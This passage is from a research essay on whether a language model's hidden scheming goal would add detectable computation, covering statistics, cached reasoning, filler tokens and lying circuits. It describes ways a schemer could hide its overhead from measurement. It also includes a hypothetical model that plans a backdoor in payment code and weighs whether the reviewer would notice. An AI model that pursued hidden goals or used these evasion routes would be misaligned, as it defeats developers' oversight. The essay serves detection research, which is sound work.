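Both calculations also assume that one layer's worth of extra reasoning delays settling by one layer. If it delayed settling by only a tenth of a layer, detecting the delay would take about 14,000 prompts instead of 140.

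Running both models on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Some prompts make any model settle late, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a sample-size formula for such paired comparisons. If the two models' settling depths correlate at *r* across prompts, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*. With a correlation of 0.9, which seems possible for two models fine-tuned from the same network, 34,500 prompts become about 3,450.

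Related prompts give a less precise estimate than the same number of independent prompts. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large once he allowed for the questions being related. Making up for that would take nine times as much data. Tokens from the same response are also related, so a thousand of them don't count as a thousand independent measurements.

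### Prompts or trained models

Adding prompts makes the comparison between two particular models more precise. But the speed argument is about what training tends to produce, so each trained model counts as only one observation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a single model from the procedure that produced it. To let others study the procedure, they trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, both set by a number called the random seed.

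Suppose that average settling depth varies among models trained in the same way with a standard deviation of 0.5 of a layer, again an illustrative figure. The difference between two such models, neither with a hidden goal, has a standard deviation of about 0.7 of a layer. With 34,500 prompts for each model, a test that uses prompts as the unit of analysis would find a significant difference about 95% of the time. A significant difference between a single pair of models would therefore not be evidence about hidden goals, and a null result would be a coincidence.

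With *σ* set to 0.5, the formula gives about 960 trained models per group to detect an overhead of 0.064 of a layer, and about four per group to detect an overhead of one layer. Each copy of BERT took four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, so training two groups of 960 models of that small size would take about 3.3 million chip-hours.

Even the figure of four is optimistic, because the formula treats *σ* as known. If researchers estimate *σ* from the same few models, four per group give a power of about 65% with an ordinary *t*-test, and it takes six to pass 80%. With three per group, some tests cannot give a significant result. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training methods with three runs each, using an exact Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the runs' ranks. The lowest *p*-value this test can return with three runs per group is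 0.10. It returned that value on every metric because the two methods' runs did not overlap, so it would be wrong to read those results as null.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch, and researchers can fine-tune a model with the goal and one without it from the same starting network. Sellam and colleagues recommend this kind of pairing, which removes variation from the starting network but not the randomness of fine-tuning itself. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same small model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, for a model with 35 billion weights, changing the seed moved the score more than any change to the data or the training recipe did. It estimates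 that confirming the largest effect, of 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 runs per group, and confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40.

A small pilot study gives only a rough estimate of this noise. From three runs, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the figure of 0.5 layers also came from three runs, detecting a one-layer overhead could take anywhere from one or two models per group to more than 150.

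The amount of noise also depends on what researchers measure. Across the same three runs, the length of the model's written reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Kaplan also found that repeated fine-tunes agreed closely. Measures of computation might therefore vary less than measures of behaviour. But a range of 20 words is still large compared with an overhead of 0.1%, which would be about a seventh of a word.

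Controlling one source of randomness hardly reduces the variation between models trained from scratch. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied. It was still 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of small models trained from different seeds also diverge during training and never fully converge again, and that the models agree less on rare words than on common ones. Settling depth depends on a model's predictions, so it probably varies with the seed too.

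### Rounding and the choice of measure

Some measures can turn a small overhead into a difference of exactly zero. Hu and colleagues define effective depth as the whole layer at which an averaged curve crosses a threshold, so a hidden goal that shifts the curve by 0.064 of a layer changes the reported depth only about one time in sixteen. In those cases the depth changes by a full layer, which overstates the overhead about sixteenfold. Using more prompts doesn't help, because the depth is rounded to a whole layer after the averaging. Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating where between two layers the curve crosses the threshold, or by recording a whole layer for each token and averaging afterwards. If tokens vary by about three layers, rounding them individually adds less than 1% to the variance.

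Computation can be measured in many ways, and a researcher may be tempted to try them all. If she runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and there is no overhead, she has a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison made, including those a researcher might not want to report. With ten tests, one common correction requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.005. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about 70% more data. Without the extra data, the correction makes a null result more likely even when the overhead is real.

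Selective reporting can also produce a misleading null result. A researcher who expects no overhead could try ten measures and publish only the one that barely responds to anything. Naming the main measure before looking at the data prevents this, and it also prevents a researcher who expects overhead from publishing only the measure that shows it.

### Showing that an overhead is negligible

An experiment can't show that an overhead is exactly zero, but it can show that the overhead is smaller than some chosen amount. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. The standard method is the "two one-sided tests" procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*.

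1. Before the experiment, choose the smallest overhead that would matter, Δ.
2. Test whether the data reject a difference of +Δ or more.
3. Test whether they reject a difference of −Δ or less.
4. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, conclude that the true difference lies between −Δ and +Δ.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in one tail.

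Combined with an ordinary significance test, the procedure has four possible outcomes. The difference may be distinguishable from zero, shown to be smaller than Δ, both, or neither. A null result on the significance test can therefore mean either that the data rule out any overhead that matters or that they are inconclusive.

Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* illustrates this with a study of mood in which a difference of half a point on the rating scale would matter. The observed difference is −0.32 points. With 15 people per group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the study is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages, it runs from −0.498 to −0.142, so the difference is clearly real but, by a narrow margin, too small to matter. A large enough study of hidden goals could likewise show a real overhead that is negligible by the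 chosen standard.

Ruling out an overhead takes slightly more data than detecting one of the same size. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires about 17.1 *σ*²/Δ² measurements per group. The illustrative standard deviations above give the following numbers per group.

| Overhead | Unit | To detect it | To rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 of a layer | prompts | 34,500 | 37,600 |
| 0.064 of a layer | trained models | 960 | 1,050 |
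| 1 layer | prompts | 140 | 155 |
| 1 layer | trained models | 4 | 5 |

If the true overhead is half of Δ, the numbers in the last column roughly triple, because the interval then has less room before it reaches the limit.

A finding of equivalence holds only for the measure and conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. He then asked both models whether they would take more resources or autonomy than a task needed. When they reasoned before answering, the model trained on harmful advice gave acceptable answers 1.2 percentage points less often, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points less to 1.4 points more. That interval is well within the 5 points either way that he had treated as no effect. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. Two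 models could likewise match in settling depth when they write out their reasoning but differ when they have to answer at once.

If a measure hardly responds to computation, as may be true of effective depth, it gives nearly the same reading for any two models. The models can then easily pass an equivalence test even if one does more computation than the other.

### The smallest overhead that would matter

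The conclusion of an equivalence test depends on Δ, and nobody has established what Δ should be for hidden goals. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a threshold use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 1,000 prompts per model and the same illustrative variation, Δ would be about 0.4 of a layer. This threshold reflects the experiment's resources and is not evidence that a smaller overhead would have no effect on training.

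The natural variation between training runs is another possible threshold for ignoring an overhead, but a smaller overhead can still matter if it is consistent. If models trained in the same way differ by half a layer, training evidently tolerates differences of that size. However, those differences are random and cancel out on average, while the overhead of a hidden goal would always count against the goal.

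Theory could supply a threshold if it predicted how large an overhead would change what training selects. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal might give a schemer an advantage worth at most 0.0001% of the model's parameters. An overhead of 0.0001% would cancel that advantage if a given percentage of computation mattered as much as the same percentage of parameters, but nobody has shown that it does. Ruling out an overhead that small would take about 38 billion prompts per model. But Carlsmith allows that his 0.1% overhead could matter less than how much room a model gets for written reasoning or how early developers stop training. In that case, even an overhead of a whole layer might not affect which goals training produces.

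An overhead too small for any experiment to detect could still matter over a long training run, because training could penalise it at each of many thousands of updates. It could also have no effect if stronger influences outweigh the penalty at every update. Until someone finds out how training responds to overheads this small, any value of Δ will be partly a guess.

Researchers can still make their results useful by reporting, as Kaplan does, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. If that range is 0.3 of a layer either way, a reader who thinks an overhead matters only if it reaches one layer can accept that the goal's overhead is negligible, but a reader who thinks 0.064 of a layer would matter cannot.

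## When the cost is spread across tokens or paid during training

A large and careful experiment can miss an overhead of a whole layer if the model does the extra work at tokens that the researchers don't examine. At every layer, a transformer turns each token's residual stream into two vectors, a key and a value, and stores both in the key-value cache. Attention at later tokens finds the relevant keys and copies in the matching values, so later tokens can use a result without the model recomputing it.

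A hidden goal's overhead could stay out of sight in three ways:

- The model works out a conclusion at one token, such as "there is no chance to act yet", and later tokens read it from the cache.
- The model does a small part of the work at each of many tokens.
- Training stores the conclusion in the weights, and the finished model never derives it.

### One layer of reasoning in a thousand tokens

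Suppose a model does one layer's worth of reasoning about its hidden goal at the first token of a 1,000-token answer, then reuses the result. Amortized over the answer, the overhead is 0.001 of a layer per token. At the final token, the model only reads the stored result, using attention heads that run anyway. A researcher who measures only that token will get a null result however many prompts she uses.

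Averaging over the whole answer could in principle detect the overhead. If settling depth varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 3 layers, as in the earlier illustrations, detecting a difference of 0.001 of a layer takes about 141 million tokens per model, or 141,000 answers. Tokens from the same answer are related, so the number needed is probably higher. If the researcher knew which token to examine, about 140 answers would be enough.

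If the model spread the same reasoning evenly over the answer, no single token would stand out. Each would settle 0.001 of a layer later, a delay detectable only by averaging over a huge sample.

The order of the layers limits what computation a model can spread across tokens. Layer 20 can use results from earlier tokens only if a layer before it computed them. Extra tokens let a network do more work in parallel, but the longest chain of dependent steps still has to fit within the network's depth. To run a longer chain, the model has to write an intermediate result into its text, which the network then processes from the first layer. The ten-step decision in Carlsmith's estimate would fit easily. A long plan in which every step builds on the last might not, in which case the model would have to write some of it down, openly or in disguise.

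Cached conclusions can also go out of date. A decision to perform well may hold for a whole conversation, but new information, such as the result of a web search, may invalidate a judgement that there is no opportunity to pursue the hidden goal. The model would then have to check again, and the overhead would recur at those points.

### Preparing for later tokens

Most of a language model's training rewards it for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious that a model would compute anything at one token just to help predict a later one. Earlier research had found that a model's internal states contain information about tokens further ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes some features because they will help later, even though they are useless for the current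 prediction. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones needed for later predictions.

Only pre-caching uses capacity that could have gone to the current prediction. A hidden goal that relied on breadcrumbs would use computation the model does anyway, which is a separate explanation for a null result.

Training can produce pre-caching because later predictions depend on earlier internal states. With ℓ(*j*) for the prediction error at position *j*, and *θ*(*i*) for the weights as the model uses them at position *i*, training adjusts the weights according to

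Σ ∂ℓ(*j*) / ∂*θ*(*i*), summed over all *i* and all *j* ≥ *i*.

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction. The terms with *j* > *i* change what the model computes at position *i* so that later predictions improve. Wu and colleagues removed these later terms, a procedure they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier tokens, but nothing in its training encourages it to prepare for later ones. The myopia gap measures how much this matters:

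myopia gap = lowest loss with myopic training − lowest loss without that restriction.

A gap near zero means that breadcrumbs are enough.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that should require pre-caching. A two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers. It usually has to return the current number, but with probability *p* it has to return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers *x*. If the model calculates each sine when the number arrives, it only has to add up ten stored results later, instead of calculating all ten sines within one layer. With *p* at 0.01, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.096. Myopic training reached 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero.

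At that value of *p*, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that the model will never need a given sine. Ordinary training still produced a model that calculated the sines in advance, and simple probes could recover each one from the first layer's output. Training can therefore make a model do work at every token that it seldom needs, and constantly checking for opportunities to pursue a hidden goal would be work of this kind. But in this task the preparation directly reduces the loss. Training would similarly reinforce preparation for a hidden goal only if it improved the model's later predictions or reward. Deciding to perform well could improve them, but checking for a chance to escape probably would not.

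The effect was much weaker in natural language. An ordinary GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for a myopic one and 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier tokens. Pre-caching therefore accounted for about 6% of what the ordinary model gained from context.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens a model's prediction of the next one. They trained a model that took its information about earlier tokens from a frozen copy of the ordinary model, so that it could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. If preparing for every later token in a text worsens the current prediction this little, preparing for one hidden goal might worsen it even less, at least in a network of this size.

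Larger models seem to pre-cache more. In Pythia, a family of open models, the myopia gap grew as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Wu and colleagues started with Pythia models that had already gone through ordinary training, so the comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2. Even the largest is far smaller than current frontier models, where the size of the gap is unknown.

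In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) traced features back to the parts of the training signal that produced them. They added a third source of features, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds because it helps at some positions also appears at positions where it is useless. If a check on a hidden goal arose this way, the model might run it at every token even if it mattered at only a few, which would make the overhead easier to find in an average.

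In Rofin and colleagues' experiments on small models trained on simple children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so pre-caching clearly helped. But features that represent grammar developed about equally well without pre-caching.

They then tested whether pre-caching explains look-ahead, the presence of information about upcoming tokens, in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time at a given token and compared the effects on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

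*Q* = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction.

If look-ahead came from pre-caching, features with a high *Q* should be the most useful for predicting tokens further ahead. Rofin and colleagues found instead that, for look-ahead of up to five tokens, these features contributed less than features that mainly affect the next token. They regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

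The evidence is weaker for hidden goals. The look-ahead test measures which features help to identify particular upcoming words. A conclusion such as "perform well for now" could influence a whole answer without making any particular word easier to predict, so the test could miss it.

The overhead of using a cached conclusion may also depend on how far back the model reads. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) compressed groups of internal states into short codes and measured how much the codes had in common. Next-token predictions drew most on recent positions, although earlier ones remained informative. How far ahead the models planned depended on the task. A model that relied on a conclusion from thousands of tokens earlier might therefore have to renew it occasionally, which would raise the overhead. However, the paper did not study goals.

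### Computation behind meaningless tokens

The clearest evidence that models can spread work over tokens comes from *Reading Between the Dots*, by Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026). They asked models questions that need an intermediate result and required an immediate answer. In some conditions, they put filler such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 upwards between the question and the answer. Filler contains no information about the problem, but each token gives the network another forward pass before it has to answer.

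In one task, the model had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In another, it had to recall a name and give one of its letters, such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. The third was a chain of equations with arbitrary variable names, which the model could solve only by calculating. The table shows accuracy with and without filler for two large open-weight models.

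| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

On the equations, every length of filler that Brauer and colleagues tried gave a significant improvement. Dots, numbers and letters in alphabetical order worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help, as we would expect if the model uses the extra positions to process a question it has already read.

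Some models hardly benefit. Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable size, improved only from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition. Brauer and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots and found no benefit in the commercial models of the time. Researchers therefore can't assume that a particular test model can spread its computation over tokens whose content doesn't reveal it.

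Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to examine what the models computed at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first number appeared at early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not. For the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the filler in the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler. The model seemed to spread its ordinary calculation over more positions, although this comparison rests on visual patterns from one task.

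A readable value need not be one that the model uses. To test this, Brauer and colleagues transplanted part of the key-value cache.

1. They ran DeepSeek V3 on a donor problem followed by 100 dots.
2. They ran it on a target problem with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value.
3. In the target run, they replaced the cached keys and values at the dots with those from the donor run.

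Across 409 pairs of equation problems, the transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases and produced exactly the donor's answer in 6.4%. The donor's answer also rose from about 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs. Simply disrupting the calculation could explain most of the changed answers, but it would not favour the donor's answer in particular, so the cache at the dots must have contained information about that answer.

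Transplants in the task with two facts showed that location matters too. Replacing the cache at all the filler positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Replacing it only at the 12 positions where the first number was often readable moved the answer up 65 places, while replacing it at the other 41 moved it up 12. Measuring at the wrong positions would have missed most of the relevant information, even though the filler was a row of identical dots.

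These experiments show that models can spread work over tokens, but not that they do so for hidden goals. The models had nothing to conceal, and the prompts included worked examples with filler. In ordinary text, a model also has to predict each word it writes, which leaves less capacity for other work than a row of dots does. Some capacity probably remains, since Chen and colleagues found that models settle early on words such as "and" and "is". If a model used that capacity for a hidden goal, its predictions might not get worse, and training would then do little to discourage the extra work.

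Researchers may not be able to read a hidden goal the way they read the dots. In the equation problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the key intermediate value was among the top two decoded numbers 82% of the time. That value was a number, which the vocabulary could express. Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to decode, and that their method can't detect computation in attention patterns or in directions unrelated to the vocabulary.

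The models sometimes wrote the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, did so in 71% of attempts when it had examples to follow and an instruction not to reason in words. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 numbers. A token count could detect a model that added filler to work on a hidden goal, because its answers would be longer, but not a model that did this work while writing words it was going to write anyway.

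### Lying before the answer begins

In a chat, a model processes formatting markers that close the user's turn and open its own. These markers carry no content and come just before the first word of the answer. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does important computation at these markers when a prompt tells it to lie about a simple fact, such as the capital of Australia.

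Huan and colleagues switched off the feedforward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, at these markers, five consecutive layers at a time. When they did this anywhere in roughly the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, its ability to lie dropped sharply, and it often told the truth instead. Truthful answers were affected much less. They also traced how information moved through the model by blocking attention selectively. Information about the subject of the question reached the markers around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reached them around layers 11 and 12. The result reached the final position before the answer around layer 13. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

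Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the markers as a scratchpad specifically for lying. The interventions show that lying depended on computation at the markers, but not that it took more computation in total. Only the prompts that asked for a lie contained an extra instruction that the model had to combine with the question. Following an honest instruction that also changes the answer, such as "name the second-largest city instead", might depend on the same positions. Unless this is tested, the scratchpad could be for following instructions in general.

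The logit lens also showed the model "rehearsing" possible lies, such as Sydney and Melbourne, at the markers before it answered. Huan and colleagues found that the model rehearses true answers too, so rehearsal alone doesn't show that lying takes extra effort.

The lies in this experiment came from a prompt, so the results don't establish where a model with a trained hidden goal would do its reasoning. They show that comparing only the answer's tokens can miss computation that determines the answer. Researchers would also have to examine the prompt and the formatting around it, which they could do with a position-by-position test.

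### Conclusions stored in the weights

Reasoning that happens during training may leave no computation to find afterwards. If training writes Carlsmith's stored conclusion, "perform well in training", into the weights, the finished model performs well without reasoning about why, just as an experienced driver stops at a red light without thinking about accidents. Only the behaviour remains, and a matched model without the goal behaves the same way.

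Storing a conclusion takes up some of the model's parameters. This replaces a speed cost with what is known in the deceptive alignment literature as a complexity cost, meaning that the model needs more parameters to represent what it has learned. The two models being compared have the same architecture and therefore the same number of parameters, so counting parameters can't detect this cost. It could appear only as the model having less room to learn something else.

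Carlsmith doesn't estimate the size of a stored conclusion, but his limit of 0.0001% on the advantage of a simpler goal gives a rough idea. He assumes that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a million of a model's trillion parameters. If the conclusion takes up about as many, storing it would remove the 0.1% of extra computation that the decision requires, but would use up to 0.0001% of the parameters. Storage could therefore cancel a schemer's advantage in simplicity as well as its disadvantage in speed.

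Training might even keep the conclusion while discarding the goal that led to it. Carlsmith observes that once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, the original goal no longer contributes to reward. The model would then have no hidden goal, and a null result would be trivially correct. Before comparing computation, researchers would have to confirm that the goal still influences the model's behaviour in at least some situations.

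Checking for an opportunity is harder to store during training than the decision to perform well. The decision can stay the same throughout training, but whether now is a good time to act depends on the current situation, so the model may have to check repeatedly. Training could do part of this work in advance by giving the model a simple rule, such as "act only if a certain phrase appears", which takes very little computation to apply. But developers could easily trigger a simple rule with a staged opportunity, so a schemer under close monitoring would need a better way to tell real opportunities from staged ones.

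If a null result occurs because the model has stored the conclusion in its weights, the overhead should be larger early in training and shrink as training continues. Comparing the two finished models can't show this, because the result is the same whether the overhead disappeared or never existed.

### What practice does to the cost of lying

Psychologists have asked a similar question about people, who generally take longer to lie than to tell the truth. *When deception becomes easy* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2015) found that lying became easier for people who had to lie on most questions, but it measured the effect only during this practice. *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) also took measurements before and after the practice.

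Forty-two students answered yes-or-no questions about what they had done that day, such as whether they had drunk water. The colour of the answer labels indicated whether they should lie. During the practice phase, one group lied on 75% of the questions, a second on 50% and a third on 25%. To create these proportions, the experimenters drilled the first group in lying about a fixed set of questions and the third group in answering that set truthfully. On the other questions, everyone lied half the time throughout. The table shows how many milliseconds longer lying took than telling the truth.

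| Share of lies in practice | Before, other questions | During, other questions | After, other questions | After, drilled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 222 | 53 | 180 | 24 |
| 50% | 148 | 145 | 171 | 131 |
| 25% | 163 | 239 | 127 | 269 |

For the students who lied most often, the extra time they needed to lie fell to 53 milliseconds during practice. Afterwards it was only 24 milliseconds on the questions they had practised lying about, but it returned to 180 on the others. They seem to have stored particular answers, with little lasting improvement in their general ability to lie.

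The result for the drilled questions is less certain than the table suggests. Before practice, lying on those questions slowed the students who would lie most often by 111 milliseconds, compared with 189 for the students who would lie least often. The change in response times after practice did not differ significantly between the groups, although the change in error rates did. With 14 people in each group and large differences between individuals, Van Bockstaele and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect or overestimated this one.

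Other experiments have found that practice makes little or no difference. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (2021) says the question is hotly debated and that no study had found lying to be faster than telling the truth.

People and language models learn in very different ways, so these findings can only suggest what to look for. If training a model resembles practice on particular questions, a hidden goal might add no measurable computation on prompts like those in the training data but still add some on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only prompts from the training data would then get a null result that did not hold for unfamiliar prompts.

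## When the goal uses machinery the model already runs

A hidden goal might add almost nothing to a model's computation, even if pursuing it takes a lot of reasoning, because the model may do most of that reasoning anyway. A capable language model already predicts what users want, has learned a great deal about how developers train models, and can write lines for a dishonest character. If the goal only reuses this processing, even a precise measurement at the right tokens would find very little extra computation.

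The total cost of a hidden goal is all the computation behind the inferences it depends on. The marginal cost is what adding the goal costs a model that already has all its other abilities:

marginal cost = computation for the task and the goal together − computation for the task alone.

Overhead is the computation a hidden goal adds to what the model already does, whereas arguments that deception takes a lot of thought often describe the total. A courier who already drives across town every day can deliver one more parcel by making a short detour, even though the whole trip is much longer. Carlsmith makes a similar point about simplicity. He argues that once a model represents concepts such as what humans would approve of, having a simpler goal makes the model only slightly simpler overall. If the model also uses those concepts on every prompt, it may already be doing much of the reasoning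 that scheming requires.

### One prompt with and without a goal

Suppose a user pastes in an online shop's payment code, mentions that a colleague will review it in the afternoon, and asks a model to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. One model's only goal is to help, while another has the hidden goal of gaining lasting access to company servers. Most of the information the second model needs is also useful to the first.

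| Inference | Use without the goal | Use for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| What the code does and where it is fragile | Finding the bug | Finding a place for a backdoor |
| What the user wants | Answering the request | Looking helpful |
| What the colleague will check | Writing a fix that passes review | Judging whether the colleague would notice a backdoor |
| Whether the shop is real or an exercise | Deciding how cautious to be | Telling a real opportunity from a test |
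| How insecure code usually looks | Avoiding it | Writing it |

The hidden goal adds only a few inferences. The model has to connect this server to its goal, weigh the value of acting now against the risk of getting caught, and choose between the honest fix and the backdoor. If it decides to wait, it writes the same fix as the other model, so those inferences are the only overhead. If it acts, it also has to disguise the backdoor and be ready to explain it.

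The table assumes that the helpful model actually makes all the inferences in the middle column, but a model can be capable of an inference without making it on every prompt. For a two-line fix, the helpful model may not predict how a suspicious reviewer thinks, in which case the hidden goal adds that computation. A scheming model may also need to predict the reviewer more accurately than a helpful one, because a mistake would get it caught instead of just requiring it to revise its code.

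There is some evidence that models have the machinery for bad behaviour before anyone trains them to behave badly. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a language model learns to simulate many human-like characters during pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of text, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that pushes the model towards harmful behaviour when strengthened. In the pre-trained model, the same feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

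The forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, quoted in a LessWrong comment about *the persona selection model*, describes a pre-trained model with circuitry that can simulate any author. Later training sets the description of the author it simulates. If a hidden goal were just a different description, the simulator might do the same amount of computation with or without it. Nobody has shown that hidden goals work this way.

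### Subtracting one network from another

Comparing two models to find what a goal adds relies on subtraction, a method the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed in 1868 for timing mental operations. In a modern version of his experiment, a person first presses a key whenever a light comes on, then only when it is red, and finally presses one key for red and another for green. Subtracting the average time for the first task from that for the second should give the time it takes to tell the colours apart, and subtracting the second from the third should give the time it takes to choose a key.

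This works only if each added operation leaves the others unchanged, an assumption called pure insertion. Critics such as the psychologist Oswald Külpe objected that a new instruction can change how a person does the whole task. For example, someone who may have to hold back might prepare their finger less before the light appears. The difference in reaction time would then include the delay from slower movement as well as the time taken to tell the colours apart.

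Two separately trained networks give even less reason to assume pure insertion, because training can change any weight. Let *T* be the work the model without the goal does on the task, *T*′ the work the other model does on the task, and *G* the extra work its goal requires. Then

measured difference = *G* + (*T*′ − *T*).

Suppose a model without the goal uses 200 attention heads for a task, while a model with the goal has learned to do the task with 190 and uses another ten for the goal. Both use 200 heads, so subtracting one total from the other shows no overhead, even though the second model does compute the goal. The second model should score worse on a hard enough task if the ten displaced heads mattered, but its score would also show no difference if they were redundant. Subtraction could also show overhead when there is no hidden goal. If extra training made the second model less efficient,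 so that it needed 210 heads for the task and none for a goal, the measured overhead would be ten heads.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did a subtraction of this kind in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned comparison models on good advice from the same field. The models trained on harmful advice showed emergent misalignment, meaning that they also behaved badly on unrelated questions, in 17% to 35% of their answers. The comparison models almost never did. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into many separate features, and subtracted each feature's average activity in the comparison model from its activity in the misaligned one.

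Training strengthened existing features for manipulation, sarcasm and breaking the model's rules, and weakened those for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity. These changes would partly cancel in a single total for each model. Most of the 200 features that changed most had no obvious connection with alignment, and the size of a feature's change did not predict whether strengthening it would cause bad behaviour. Even subtracting feature by feature can therefore draw attention to the wrong features.

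Vetter and colleagues also produced the behaviour without any harmful training. Strengthening one existing feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening a feature only adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a large change in behaviour need not require a long chain of new reasoning. But the misaligned models gave openly harmful answers and did not have to wait for an opportunity or hide anything. A hidden goal would need most of its extra inferences for that waiting and hiding.

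### Components shared between tasks

Models can use the same components for different tasks, so a hidden goal may not need machinery of its own. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence of such reuse. In GPT-2 Medium, a small model by current standards, about 78% of the attention heads in the circuit for one task also belonged to the circuit for another. The first task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the second was to name the colour of an object in a list.

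Later work has made such overlaps harder to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. With one of its two methods, circuits made of attention heads and whole feedforward blocks had an average overlap of 0.56, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Disabling a task's own circuit did just 0.7 percentage points more damage than disabling another task's. When the circuits were made of individual neurons instead, unrelated tasks shared almost nothing, and the difference in damage was 29.4 points.

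Much of the overlap between larger components may come from parts that every task needs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, a 2025 study of language and reasoning tasks, found that every circuit included every feedforward block. Removing the parts common to all tasks cut each circuit to half its size or less. Overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, which is less than the overlap between the circuits one of the methods found for two different tasks.

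Two tasks can also use the same component without using the same computation. A feedforward block contains thousands of neurons, which can represent different features at the same time. A hidden goal saves computation only when it reuses results the model has already computed for the task. Counting the blocks involved can't distinguish this from separate computation in the same block.

Tasks seem to share more neurons when they involve the same type of reasoning. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with between 24 and 123 billion weights. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks of the same type and 3.0% between tasks of different types. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered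 accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same type and by 2.5 points on tasks of a different type.

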